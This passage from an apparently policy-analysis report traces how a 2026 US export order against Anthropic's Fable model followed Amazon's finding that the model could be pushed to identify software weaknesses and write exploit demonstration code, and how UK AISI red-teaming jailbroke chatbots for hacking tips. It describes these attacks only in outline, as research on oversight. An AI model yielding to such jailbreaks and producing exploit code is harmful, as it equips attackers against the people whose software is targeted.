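The sequence of events fits the Amazon explanation best. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a weakness. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the administration on Thursday 11 June, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which draws on Politico. Within a day, officials including Scott Bessent, Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had met to discuss the model. Three calls with Amodei followed.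 Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a source familiar with Anthropic's position who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable. The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no details of the security concern.

Other explanations may also be partly right. One of Politico's sources said the administration had asked Amazon for its opinion, which would mean officials were already worried. A breakdown of trust could explain why they issued an immediate order instead of holding further talks. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Amodei thought the officials had misunderstood a narrow problem.

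Kessler gave the only detailed account on the record. He told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department and named the US centre. By his account, a finding by the centre led directly to one of the strongest actions any government has taken against an AI company.

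Transformer describes nearly the opposite. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The tests seem to have had little effect on them. Some of this account also relies on unnamed sources.

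The centre's tests probably didn't cause the order. Officials acted about a day after Amazon's warning, not when they got the centre's results, and they gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, without telling it what the centre had found. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the centre's researchers also agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the centre's findings were evidence against a ban. But Anthropic benefits from this description, and the centre can't easily confirm or correct it, because officials had reportedly told it that month to stop publishing its assessments.

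On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of those who had prepared them. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether models already on the market had the same abilities. Anthropic's own tests suggested that they did. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same software weaknesses, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

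The centre may have had more influence on the end of the ban. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the order. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and the centre tested it. The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

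The tests may have helped to persuade the department, as that sequence suggests, but Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles were pressing it to reopen access anyway. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's formal notice, which refers to an evaluation by the export-control bureau. Kessler said that the bureau left assessment to the centre. The bureau may have relied on the centre's work, but outsiders can't check this without seeing either evaluation.

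In this case a safety finding changed policy within about a day, but it came from a company. Jassy could reach senior officials directly, and his warning was more believable because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Officials also had a legal tool available. Kessler explained that a letter telling a company it needs an export licence doesn't require the multi-department review that a licence application does. But the tool fitted the problem badly. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls are meant for goods and information that cross borders, whereas customers abroad use a model that stays on American computers.

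The US centre may gain better access to models from an episode in which its findings seem to have had little influence. After the ban, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as computing power and staff to help with testing. Kessler said that companies now know his bureau can limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's June order. This threat gives other developers a reason to cooperate with testing.

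### UK AISI, the developers and the missing law

UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times. In the spring of 2026, its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team, says companies strengthen their systems this way.

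Davies is describing his own team's success, so his account needs support from other sources. The developers provide some by crediting UK AISI with several findings in their safety documents. This is better evidence than general praise for the institute, because companies have some reason not to publicise their own flaws. But they also benefit from showing that a government has examined their models. Anthropic cited the British tests in its defence on the day of the American export order, which Weiss would have called using research as ammunition.

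UK AISI has probably influenced companies' safeguards, but the size of its influence is unknown. Proving that a test made a model safer would require evidence that the institute broke a safeguard, the company changed it, and the same attack then failed. The institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders rarely see all three steps. They also can't tell how many of the flaws a company would have found by itself.

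The link to other parts of the British government is easier to trace. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Ministers repeated its findings within days in an open letter to business leaders, and the National Cyber Security Centre later published advice alongside the Zero Energy result. In both cases, officials named the institute's work.

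UK AISI may also have influenced other governments. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia has since set up its own institute. Olivia Shen, who helped organise the visit, calls the British institute a template. But Australia had already signed up to the international network at Seoul, so it might have created an institute without the visit.

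The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, so the idea had political support before most of these findings existed. The institute has since published increasingly serious results, but Britain still has no frontier AI law.

Andy Burnham cited the institute when he called for international guardrails, so doubt about the evidence probably doesn't explain the ministers' response. He more likely accepts the warning but prefers to act with other countries, perhaps because a British law alone could not control American companies and might discourage them from sharing their models. Secrecy could also be a reason, since Parliament can't respond to findings that only agencies and companies have seen.

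UK AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, so the lack of a law is not necessarily a failure on its part. But the lack of a law does limit what advice from inside government can achieve, because no one has a duty to act on it. Companies fix particular flaws and agencies warn the public, but a developer can still refuse further testing.

### Design features and outcomes

| Case | Did the decision-maker commission it? | Freedom to publish | Statutory role | Staff inside government | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
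|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's expert report | Yes | Yes | No | No | SB 53, without audits | Fairly strong for the signature, weak for the contents |
| Company safety framework | No | Yes | No | No | Rules in the EU and three American states | Strong that the idea spread, weak that research drove it |
| Independent verifiers | No | Yes | No | No | A voluntary scheme in California | Strong for Fathom's role, weak for the expert report's |
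| US centre's tests of Fable and Mythos | Unclear | No, according to press reports | No | Yes | Little visible effect on the ban, perhaps some on its end | Moderate at best, as the accounts conflict |
| UK AISI | Partly | In practice, not by law | No | Yes | Fixes by developers and official advice, but no law | Strong for the advice, moderate for the fixes |

The most useful comparison is between the US centre and UK AISI. Both have technical staff inside government and no statutory role, but only UK AISI could publish freely in the summer of 2026, and its influence is easier to see. Publication itself may partly explain this, because an unpublished finding leaves fewer traces even if it persuades a minister. UK AISI also has more money and closer ties to the prime minister's office, so the comparison can't show how much publishing contributed.

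The three cases that produced laws all came from people outside government, but that doesn't show that outsiders are more effective. The outsiders were proposing rules, whereas the two institutes were testing models and had no bill to promote. The cases also leave out the many proposals from outsiders that nobody adopts.

Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and five cases can cover only a few of them. None of the bodies had a statutory role in the decision, so these cases can't show whether having one would help. The best evidence on that comes from other fields, such as the Climate Change Committee's part in Britain's net-zero target. The cases also overlap, since SB 53 appears in two of them and politicians cited the same expert report for both SB 53 and SB 813. All five come from rich Western governments with unusually good press coverage.

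A law or a fixed safeguard is also only a step towards less risk. SB 813 and the RAISE Act do not take effect until January 2027, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are due in 2028. Even then, a year without a serious accident would be weak evidence that these measures work, because such accidents may be rare with or without them.
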